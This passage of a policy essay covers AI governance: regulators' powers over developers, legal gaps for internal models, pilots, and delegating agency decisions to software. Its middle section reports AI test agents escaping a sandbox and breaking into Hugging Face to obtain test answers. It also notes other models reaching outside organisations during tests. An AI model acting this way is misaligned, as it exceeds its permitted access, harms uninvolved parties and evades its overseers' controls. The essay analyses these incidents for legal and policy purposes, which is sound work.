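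Evidence about AI goes out of date as fast as draft rules do. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's procurement appeal board. GPT-4.1 did well on the legal knowledge questions when it could look things up, but its written rulings contained what the examiners called "cardinal errors". Anyone who ruled out machine judges on that basis would soon have had to explain GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident test, although that test was easier. In *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) describes governments as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". Opponents of waiting argue that a country that holds back will meanwhile fall behind its rivals and lose companies to other countries.

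Legislators only have to keep up with the agencies and companies that put inventions to use, though, and these move more slowly than inventors. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the use of AI in high-stakes work lags far behind what developers can build, because organisations must change how they operate and prove that the result is safe. This gives legislators some time, unless a government decides to eliminate the lag, as the United Arab Emirates is trying to do with its two-year plan.

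The argument about rivals applies mainly to building AI, and much less to using AI to make decisions about people. A country whose tax office automates two years after its neighbour's will spend more on staff in the meantime, but it won't lose its independence. Defence against cyberattacks is different because an attacker's software may act before an official has read the alert. A government may therefore have to authorize fast automatic responses before it has worked out detailed rules.

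### Regulators will need AI to govern AI

If AI systems do more in a day than inspectors can read in a year, a regulator will need AI to know what it is regulating. Democratic governance of AI then cannot be complete before governance by AI starts.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, expects this to happen and gives examples of the work involved. Someone must set the thresholds at which a model needs a full safety evaluation, by combining evidence about the model's abilities with evidence about threats in fields from biology to cybersecurity, and decide where to send the limited number of red teams, the specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. If access to computing power becomes essential to ordinary life, someone will also have to allocate it. Caputo takes these examples largely from inside AI companies, but a public regulator would face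 similar tasks, and an AI system might do the analysis better than the regulator's staff.

The regulator would then depend on a system that it may not be able to check. Caputo warns that people may not understand such a system's decisions or be able to tell whether it is serving their interests. A regulator that inspects a developer's models with that developer's own software may miss the faults the two share. And if its inspectors stop reading records themselves, they may lose the ability to do so within a few years.

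This objection shows that a country can't finish governing AI before it starts using AI to govern, but a legislature can still decide the sequence separately for each power. A regulator can let software search incident reports long before it lets software keep a product off the market. Even searching needs a check, because inspectors won't see the reports that the software misses. The regulator could plant reports with known violations among the real ones and count how many the software finds, have staff read a random sample, and buy software from more than one supplier. Caputo suggests that an accountable person might still need to accept or reject a proposed threshold, and borrows further safeguards from the law that controls public agencies.

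### Voters can oppress people, and companies can capture the rules

The case for democratic rules assumes that democratic control is benign. Liberals since John Stuart Mill have warned that a majority can oppress people as thoroughly as a king. The Dutch members of parliament who pushed for strict action against benefit fraud were all fairly elected. A legislature with power over AI models could also require chatbots to avoid subjects that offend most voters, which would restrict what everyone else can read.

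Economists add that regulators know less than the people they regulate and often end up serving their interests. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A giant company can easily afford a $10 million safety test that would bankrupt a start-up, so it may lobby for the test to be required. Professions do this too. A ban on legal advice from AI protects clients from bad advice, but it also protects lawyers from cheap competition. In a free market, by contrast, a customer who dislikes one company's rules can go to another.

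That works for a chatbot's users, who can switch, and the critics are right that the state should do little there. It fails for a seller who depends on a single marketplace and for a benefits claimant, who cannot take her claim to a competing government. Without public rules, these people would be subject to private rules or an agency's discretion, and companies could get their way without having to capture a regulator.

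As Robodebt showed, a government with software no longer needs thousands of officials to go along with a bad policy. People who distrust majorities therefore have particular reason to want stricter limits on governance by AI, with individual rights and independent courts in place before the state automates. They also have reason to want AI laws narrow enough for a small company to follow.

### Reforming institutions instead of shielding them

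Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations set. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they think both sides of this dispute tend to ask the wrong question. One side expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and it includes critics of the industry who see slowing AI down as the main protection. The other side treats existing professions and agencies as fixed and wants technology to fit around them.

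Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They would go further than many people and ask whether trials could be faster without being less safe. They also want resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm from AI, to become central to managing its risks, and call it the most neglected defence. For a benefits office, this would mean fixing slow appeals and outdated records as well as debating whether to buy the software.

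They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. The objection is fair against a government that postpones AI and changes nothing in the meantime. But their own programme also needs time, because agencies reform slowly. A government that automated its benefits office this year would rely on appeal procedures it had not yet fixed.

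### Designs between waiting and not waiting

Legislators can also let a machine start work under conditions that limit the damage.

| Design | What it limits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time-limited pilot | The number of people affected | Officials expand it whatever it shows |
| Law that expires unless renewed | How long the permission lasts | Legislators renew it out of habit |
| Approval by level of risk | Which systems may start without a check | Officials rate a dangerous system as safe |
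| Use only where decisions can be undone | Lasting harm | The correction comes too late to help |

A pilot is worth running only if bad results can stop the project. Robodebt's pilots showed that most people would not get in touch, but the department went ahead. Senegal's experiment was better designed because inspectors and software worked side by side in the same year. If the tax authority had switched to the algorithm, it would have collected less and might have blamed the economy. In Colorado, hospitals supplied the measure of success, so the agency did not judge its own results.

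Even a good pilot can miss rare faults. England's motorway cameras made about one error in every 2,300 activations. If errors occurred at random at that rate, a pilot with 1,000 activations would have had a 65 per cent chance of including none. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the pilot ends, particularly where one error can ruin somebody.

An expiry date is safer on permission to use AI than on a law restricting it, as long as the people who can do the work are still there. If parliament deadlocks, expired permission returns the work to them, while an expired restriction leaves AI unrestricted. Once an agency has let those people go, legislators will have little choice but to renew the permission. They may renew it even if the people are still there. The United States Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent.

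Approval by level of risk, as in the EU's AI Act, reserves scrutiny for the systems that could do the most harm, but it can delay useful ones. After the United States tightened drug approval in 1962, critics complained of a "drug lag" that kept useful medicines from patients, and a slow AI regulator could likewise keep a good triage tool out of hospitals. Regulators can also put a system in the wrong risk category. Robodebt's software only did division, so officials who judged risk by technical sophistication would have approved it. They would have done better to consider what happens to a person when the system is wrong.

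The last design concerns whether an agency can undo a mistake, which is easiest before the decision takes effect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates such a system for food benefits in the United States. From October 2027, states that make errors in 6 per cent or more of benefit spending will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits, and some have considered leaving the programme to avoid this. Waiting for perfect rules could therefore leave poor families without food benefits. In the simulation, a caseworker first assesses the claim. A language model then compares the file with the caseworker's figures and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. A second member of staff checks each flag and either dismisses it or sends the case back before any money goes out.

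Many states already use statistical scores to choose which cases to recheck. In Chohlas-Wood's main scenario, relying on those scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with the AI flags. The scenario assumes that the model would catch 80 per cent of the errors visible in the documents and that 80 per cent of its flags would be right. Nobody has shown that a real system performs this well, and no system could flag income that an applicant never mentioned. But a state could try the AI flags at little risk to claimants, since a false flag would take up about five minutes of a reviewer's time.

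An agency can undo some errors much more easily than others. It can absorb an overpayment, but if it wrongly stops a family's benefits, back pay six months later will not undo an eviction. A legislature could therefore combine the four designs in, for example, a two-year trial. Software could approve claims but would have to pass every possible refusal to a caseworker, and the permission would lapse unless members voted to renew it after seeing the error rate. The agency would save very little money during the trial because it would have to pay for both the software and a full staff of caseworkers.

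## What powers would governments need over the companies that build AI?

A benefits agency running a trial like this one can limit what the software decides and switch it off. But the agency will know much less about how a company trained the underlying model or how the model behaved in the company's tests. To govern how AI is built as well as how it is used, a government needs powers over developers.

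A government would need the power to define which companies and models its rules cover, obtain information about them, test the models independently, and permit, restrict or stop them. It would also need to be able to punish companies that break the rules and make sure that people they harm can get compensation. It would need staff, money and computing power for this work, and it would have to answer to courts and a legislature for how it uses these powers.

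No government performs all seven fully. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act includes rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks), which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Act's rules for high-risk uses start later. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Congress has passed nothing comparable, though members have proposed several bills. China has regulated generative AI services for the public since 2023.

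| Function | European Union | California | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define who is covered | Strictest duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue over $500 million | No general definition | Services offered to the public in China |
| Obtain information | Can demand documents; developers must report serious incidents | Risk summaries and incident reports | Mostly what companies volunteer | Filings before launch; incident reports |
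| Test | Can demand access to a model | No power in SB 53 | By agreement with companies | Security assessment before launch |
| Permit, restrict or stop | Can order limits, withdrawal or recall | Only through a court | No general power | Can block or suspend a service |
| Punish and compensate | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Older laws, such as the ban on deceptive business practices | Older laws on data and cybersecurity |
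| Have the capacity | More than 140 staff | Attorney general and emergency services office | Up to $10 million for a testing institute in 2024 | National and provincial internet regulators |
| Answer for its conduct | Court of Justice, European Parliament | Courts, state legislature | Courts, Congress | Government and Communist Party superiors |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a test OpenAI was running in July 2026 to see how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The researchers had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Then, apparently without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models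 and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The damage was modest, but the agents had attacked a company that had no part in the test, and they ran on models more capable than any the public could buy. The case therefore shows what governments could do about a developer's conduct before it sells a model.

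### Which models does the law cover?

A regulator can't question a company that its law doesn't reach, so the other functions depend on the definition. Both the EU and California identify the most advanced models mainly by the computing power used to train them. For a typical language model, engineers estimate this as

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's of 10²⁶.

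The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold. The European Commission explains systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which should help its definition stay useful for longer than a fixed number would.

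It is harder to say when a model comes under the law. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the break-in to a research model it used only internally. The AI Act is a product law. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and it defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), argues from these definitions that the duties to test models, secure them and report incidents may not apply to a model its developer never meant to release.

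The Commission disagrees. It told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. This reading is easiest to accept for a model that the company later sells, and much harder to reconcile with the definitions if the model never leaves the company.

Two legal analyses find other ways that the EU AI Act could apply to such models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, identifies four, but treats the exception for scientific research as an especially complex obstacle. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, consider that exception narrow, because it covers only systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A model that writes a company's product code every day is not used solely for that purpose.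 The Act also applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use".

OpenAI's agents, however, were taking a test. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Although the agents ended up in the real world, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials. The Commission may try to avoid the problem by examining what OpenAI did before the test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

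European legislators could settle the dispute by amending the definition, and they have good reason to do so before a court has to. If the exemption covers any model still in the laboratory, a company can avoid the strictest duties by keeping its most capable model to itself. China's 2023 rules leave a similar gap because they exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. California's law explicitly covers internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that it doesn't define "extensively", which helps determine when the law's duties on internal use apply.

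### Who had to tell whom?

The public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face because the company discovered it itself and chose to announce it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI chose to disclose that the agents were its own.

American law may not have required OpenAI to say anything. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four kinds of incident in the definition involve actual injury or damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

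OpenAI's agents certainly got round its controls, and the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. But it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every means they could find. It is also unclear whether a break-in that injured nobody and did little financial damage showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that an official would need the information in a report to decide whether the law required one. They want companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody gets hurt.

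A wider duty could give a small regulator more paperwork than it can handle. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let companies send a simple notice when an urgent report would interfere with fixing the problem, and give details later. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, but an official judging the Hugging Face case would also want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether its staff had seen similar behaviour before.

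The EU's reporting duty is broader. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

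OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but might not require one for future incidents. OpenAI had not reported an earlier escape in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report of that incident too.

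At the time of the break-in, the AI Office could ask OpenAI questions but could not compel answers. It gained that power on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. OpenAI had already supplied documents voluntarily, as had Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A company that leaves something important out of a formal reply risks a fine.

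California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had to use compulsion. His office announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on the 30th. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but the complaint that followed in November alleges that it admitted more than 80 to investigators.

SB 53 alone would probably not have produced that number. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but Kwon and Casper note that it doesn't require the underlying test data or assign anyone to verify the summaries. They point out that regulators need information to know where to look, but can get it only by looking. Employees can help by telling regulators where to look. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers. The AI Office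 has opened a confidential channel for people who work with developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Testing a model and stopping it

A company's documents can be honest and still wrong, as OpenAI's confidence in its sandbox showed. The AI Act therefore allows the Commission to test a model itself. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office begins by demanding documents. If these are not enough, or if its scientific advisers formally warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and require access to it, including its source code.

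How inspectors access a model affects what their tests can show. If they send questions through the company's own interface, the company can see the questions and could prepare the model for the next round. Running the model on government computers would avoid this, but the regulator would need powerful machines, enough security to prevent the model's theft, and a way to contain the model during tests. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of dangerous abilities, so a government that demands more of these tests needs better sandboxes.

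SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to testing for catastrophic risks, but it does not let the state do its own tests. The federal testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Britain also set up its AI Security Institute without a legal power to demand access. Companies have reasons to cooperate, since expert testers find faults that the companies would like to fix. But when access is voluntary, a company can refuse to let an institute test the model that worries the company most.

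If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, limit the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These are strong powers over a product, but withdrawal and recall have no effect on a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and was using another. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out measures such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company solves the safety problem.

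The AI Act does not generally require developers to get permission before they train or release a model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit their plans to a regulator before they test a medicine on people. A licence for large training runs would fill the gap, but officials would have to judge the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet. A narrower permit could cover the riskiest activities, such as testing a model's hacking skills with its filters off. A regulator could inspect the sandbox before such a test begins.

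China requires companies to get permission before launching a public chatbot that could influence public opinion, which means passing a security assessment and filing details with the internet regulator. Under a technical standard from 2024, the company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers sampled must be acceptable. Inciting people to subvert state power is first on the standard's list of unacceptable content. A government that can block dangerous models can therefore use the same power to block criticism of itself.

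Kwon and Casper examine the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an American bill introduced in September 2025. It would give federal officials more control by letting them request a model's code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). But its enforcement provisions would apply only once a company released a model externally, so even this stricter bill would not have restricted OpenAI's internal research model.

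### Fines, court orders and compensation

An order has little effect if the fine for ignoring it is small. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access to a model, or fails to take a required measure. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could reach roughly $390 million.

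As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was a long way from fining anyone and had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that it was still assessing both companies' replies and that proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. The break-in also happened before the Commission could impose fines, though the duties had applied since August 2025. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiries as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

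Experience with social media suggests that a case could take years to produce a result. The European Commission opened a case against X under the EU's Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. Christoph thinks opening such cases quickly still changed how platforms behaved, because they saw that the Commission was willing to use its powers.

California went to court sooner, when Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. A public nuisance interferes with rights the community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about safety and put the public at risk, and he wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone,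 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, including independent ones.

The suit seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. When a company misleads the public, courts can instead count its separate communications. A California appeal court did so in 2022 when it upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading people about pelvic implants. A court order could matter more than either sum, since it might require OpenAI to change how it tests unreleased models.

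OpenAI has some reason to complain about being singled out. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test, and a lawsuit against one developer sets no clear standard for the others. But an attorney general has to use existing laws, and old, general ones gave California its quickest way to act, just as the fortnightly income rule gave Australians a way to challenge Robodebt. A judge can order a company to stop a harmful practice but is poorly equipped to write safety rules for a whole industry.

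These fines would not automatically compensate victims. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, according to Huxiu, so no court has decided what OpenAI might owe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets individuals claim for harm from defective software, but a business like Hugging Face would have to rely on other law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, raised another difficulty with Soares, which is that the directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. If that argument worked for AI agents, a company could cite the escape that caused the harm as its defence. Courts could avoid this by asking what the developer had done to prevent the escape.

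### Forty specialists and more than thirty companies

Governments need skilled staff to use their legal powers. Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. With more than 30 companies receiving information requests, the unit had little more than one staff member per company. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called for at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

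The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping human control. Most of the experts work in universities, and the others work in research organisations and charities. They can advise on methods or warn of a risk, but they cannot replace full-time inspectors, who have time to read a company's records.

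Britain's AI Security Institute has a larger technical staff. In 2025 it said it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The American institute started with much less funding. Congress allotted it up to $10 million in 2024. Christoph's estimate for Alphabet implies annual revenue above €300 billion, so the company takes in more than the British institute's yearly budget every three hours.

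Regulators don't need to match these sums, because they can make a company pay for an audit or hand over its test results. But somebody in government must be able to tell a good safety test from a poor one. Such people are hard to hire because of what AI companies pay, and a regulator that relies on the industry for its experts may come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable.

Arnold and Llerena point out that US states often lack the expertise to handle national security threats, yet some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. A state agency could therefore receive an alarming report that the federal government never sees. The EU can share confidential information with non-EU countries under suitable agreements, and Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this option.

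### Who governs the regulator?

A body that can inspect a company's secrets and take its product off the market could favour one company over another, or punish a company whose chatbot offends the government, so its decisions need an outside check. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

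These rights protect companies, but citizens also need to know when a regulator does too little. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission's AI Office describes private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice. Such talks can correct a problem faster than a lawsuit, and companies may speak more freely in them. But because the talks are private, the public can't tell whether the office has secured a real change or accepted an excuse.

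A legislature can demand information from the agencies that oversee AI companies. The AI Office's staffing figures became public because Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, and a commissioner had to answer. In Bovens's terms, the Parliament acted as a forum. It could also ask how many dialogues ended in a change to a model, and the answer would not reveal any company's secrets. From 2027, California's emergency services office must give the state legislature an annual report containing combined, anonymised information about the incidents that developers disclose.

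Federal policy in the United States has been easier to reverse because much of it rests on presidential orders. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Both presidents were elected, but Congress had not passed either policy into law. Legislation could have made them harder to reverse. Chinese regulators have more control over public launches of AI than either American president claimed, but voters there cannot remove the officials who decide what those launches may include, and the courts are not independent of the Communist Party.

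### Anthropic's delay

Companies can restrain themselves much faster than a legislature can restrain them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would use the time to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

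The six-week delay gives Anthropic's safety staff more time and shows that a leading company can pause without collapsing, but its effect on the wider danger is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's ‘We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2’* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Anthropic continues smaller experiments during the delay, and its competitors have not agreed to stop their own training.

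The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so the true figure could be quite different. A few days might still be useful if they gave researchers time to find a serious fault. If other companies followed, the effect could grow, since much of the pressure to hurry comes from fear that a competitor won't wait.

But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and decides what counts as the training run it has postponed. Nobody outside the company has the power to check whether it is keeping its word, or to extend the delay if six weeks is too short. Anthropic can also change its mind, as it did in February 2026 when it dropped earlier commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited this decision in a statement that the Center for AI Safety organised that November. Anthropic may have had sensible reasons, but the public had no vote on the commitments or on their removal.

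Even a permanent promise would not give Anthropic the right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear, just as choosing a sensible speed limit would not give a retired engineer the right to fine drivers. Public governance would let people outside the company set the terms, check whether the company complied, and enforce the same terms against a competitor that had promised nothing.

Under the AI Act, a developer in formal talks with the Commission can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. In principle, these could include a promise not to start a training run until certain security measures were in place. But a promise about an unreleased model would raise the dispute over the research exemption again, and the Commission could not bind a developer over which the Act had no authority. Unless a public body gains that authority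 and uses it, Anthropic can decide for itself when to start its training run.

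## What must a government settle before it lets a machine decide?

Rules for developers don't settle what a public body may do with the AI it buys. A housing office could buy a model that passed every safety test and still have no right to let it refuse a claim. The office needs to know whether the law lets it hand over that power, and then what it owes the people whose claims the model will decide.

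### Can an agency pass its power to software?

American lawyers have argued about this at length because the Constitution gives all federal lawmaking power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give that power away. But it does pass broad laws and let agencies fill in the details, and the Supreme Court allows this if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a recognisable aim or standard for the agency to follow. This test is easy to pass. The Court has accepted instructions as vague as regulating "in the public interest", and it has struck down laws for failing the test only in 1935.

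The major questions doctrine is stricter. When an agency claims power over something of vast economic or political importance, courts look for clear authorization from Congress. In 2022 the Supreme Court relied on this doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal.

Neither doctrine was written with machines in mind, and both mainly concern the power Congress gives to agencies. An agency that uses software to make decisions passes that power on again. American courts usually let agencies delegate to their own staff and are more suspicious of delegation to outsiders, but software doesn't fit either category.

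The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies can use machine learning within these limits. Before a program can learn, someone has to specify in a formula what it should predict or maximise. That formula is much more precise than "the public interest", so a law that gives an official enough guidance should also give enough for software. Coglianese and Lehr compare algorithms to measuring instruments such as thermometers, which agencies can use without delegating power to them. They add that courts distrust delegation to private parties largely because those parties have their own interests, and an algorithm has none.

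This argument is strongest for a program that predicts one thing, such as whether a factory will fail an inspection. Even then, a precise formula may not be the one legislators wanted. Engineers chose the exact weights for safety and delay in the speed-limit software near Nashville, for example. The argument is weaker for a large language model, because its developer decided what to train it for before the agency wrote any instructions. The company that sells the software also has its own interests, even if the software doesn't.

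Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes problems with much simpler programs. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system while turning the law into code. No legislator had approved those rules, but they affected who received food and medical aid. Citron argues that programmers can make policy without the public notice and debate that American law normally requires for a new rule. She would let agencies automate fixed rules, such as an income limit, and keep people in charge of standards that call for judgement.

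Citron and Ryan Calo made a broader objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. An agency that relies on software its own staff can't explain gives up the qualities that justified its power. In some of their examples, officials who had cut disabled people's home care could not explain in court how the software had calculated the new hours.

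Coglianese and Lehr are probably right that the Constitution doesn't forbid automated decisions. But the courts' test is so lenient that passing it is weak evidence that legislators chose what the software does. Citron's question is more useful to an agency, because the agency can answer it by comparing each rule in the code with the law.

### What AI could learn from agencies

Caputo uses the same body of law to work out which parts of governing AI people could hand to AI systems. Congress has long had to oversee agencies that know more than it does and may drift from the purpose it gave them. Caputo sees the same two problems with capable AI and suggests borrowing the remedies that law provides.

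People would delegate only for specific purposes and with clear guidance. Humans would design or closely direct the rules on some matters, such as thresholds for the most serious risks and the military use of autonomous AI. The AI would have to give reasons for its decisions. A judge may be unable to tell whether an agency's chemistry is right but can check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons instead of ones it made up afterwards. The AI would also have to take public comments and respond to them, as American agencies do when they propose a rule. A person would have to approve any very large change.

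Caputo is optimistic about finding out an AI system's reasons, because researchers may learn to read its workings better than anyone can read an official's mind. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law doesn't fit many of the problems AI raises.

The comparison with officials is weakest on Caputo's main worry, which is how to supervise something more expert than its supervisor. When an official invents a reason, there are emails, drafts and colleagues who remember the meeting, and a court can question the official under oath. A language model can write a convincing reason that played no part in producing its answer. Officials also have jobs and budgets to lose, which is part of why they obey courts.

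If one inspector at an agency misreads a rule, another may notice, but every copy of a model is likely to misread it in the same way. Replies to public comments would also be weaker evidence that the government had considered them. When a small staff answers 5,000 comments, it has to spend time on them, and some of the comments may change its mind. An AI system could write 5,000 polite replies in an hour without the comments affecting any decision.

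Caputo's requirements therefore work better as duties on the officials who use the AI. The officials would have to give the reasons, answer the comments and defend the result in court.

### Four sets of rules for public bodies

Several governments have set out duties of this kind. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has had a *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* since 2019. American agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The EU's AI Act has rules for "high-risk" uses, and Britain has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

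| Rules | Legal force | What they cover | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive | Government policy | Systems that make or help make decisions about people's legal rights or interests | April 2020 |
| M-25-21 | Government policy | "High-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects | April 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | AI for listed purposes, such as assessing claims for public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
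| Britain's standard | Government policy | Tools that strongly influence decisions about the public or deal with it directly | 2024, for central departments |

The EU had planned to apply its rules for these uses from August 2026, but a few days before the deadline it postponed them by 16 months, as the National Law Review explains. Rules for AI inside products follow in 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Rules that nobody knew how to meet would have been hard to enforce, but public bodies can meanwhile keep using systems that the EU considers high-risk. The original Act gave these bodies until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

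Whether a rule covers a system also depends on the rule's definitions. M-25-21 excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, and the AI Act generally does too. Robodebt's software only followed such rules, so neither would have covered it. Canada's Directive includes rule-based programs, so it would cover a new system like Robodebt's. But the Directive does not apply to systems that departments acquired before April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

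### Before the housing office buys anything

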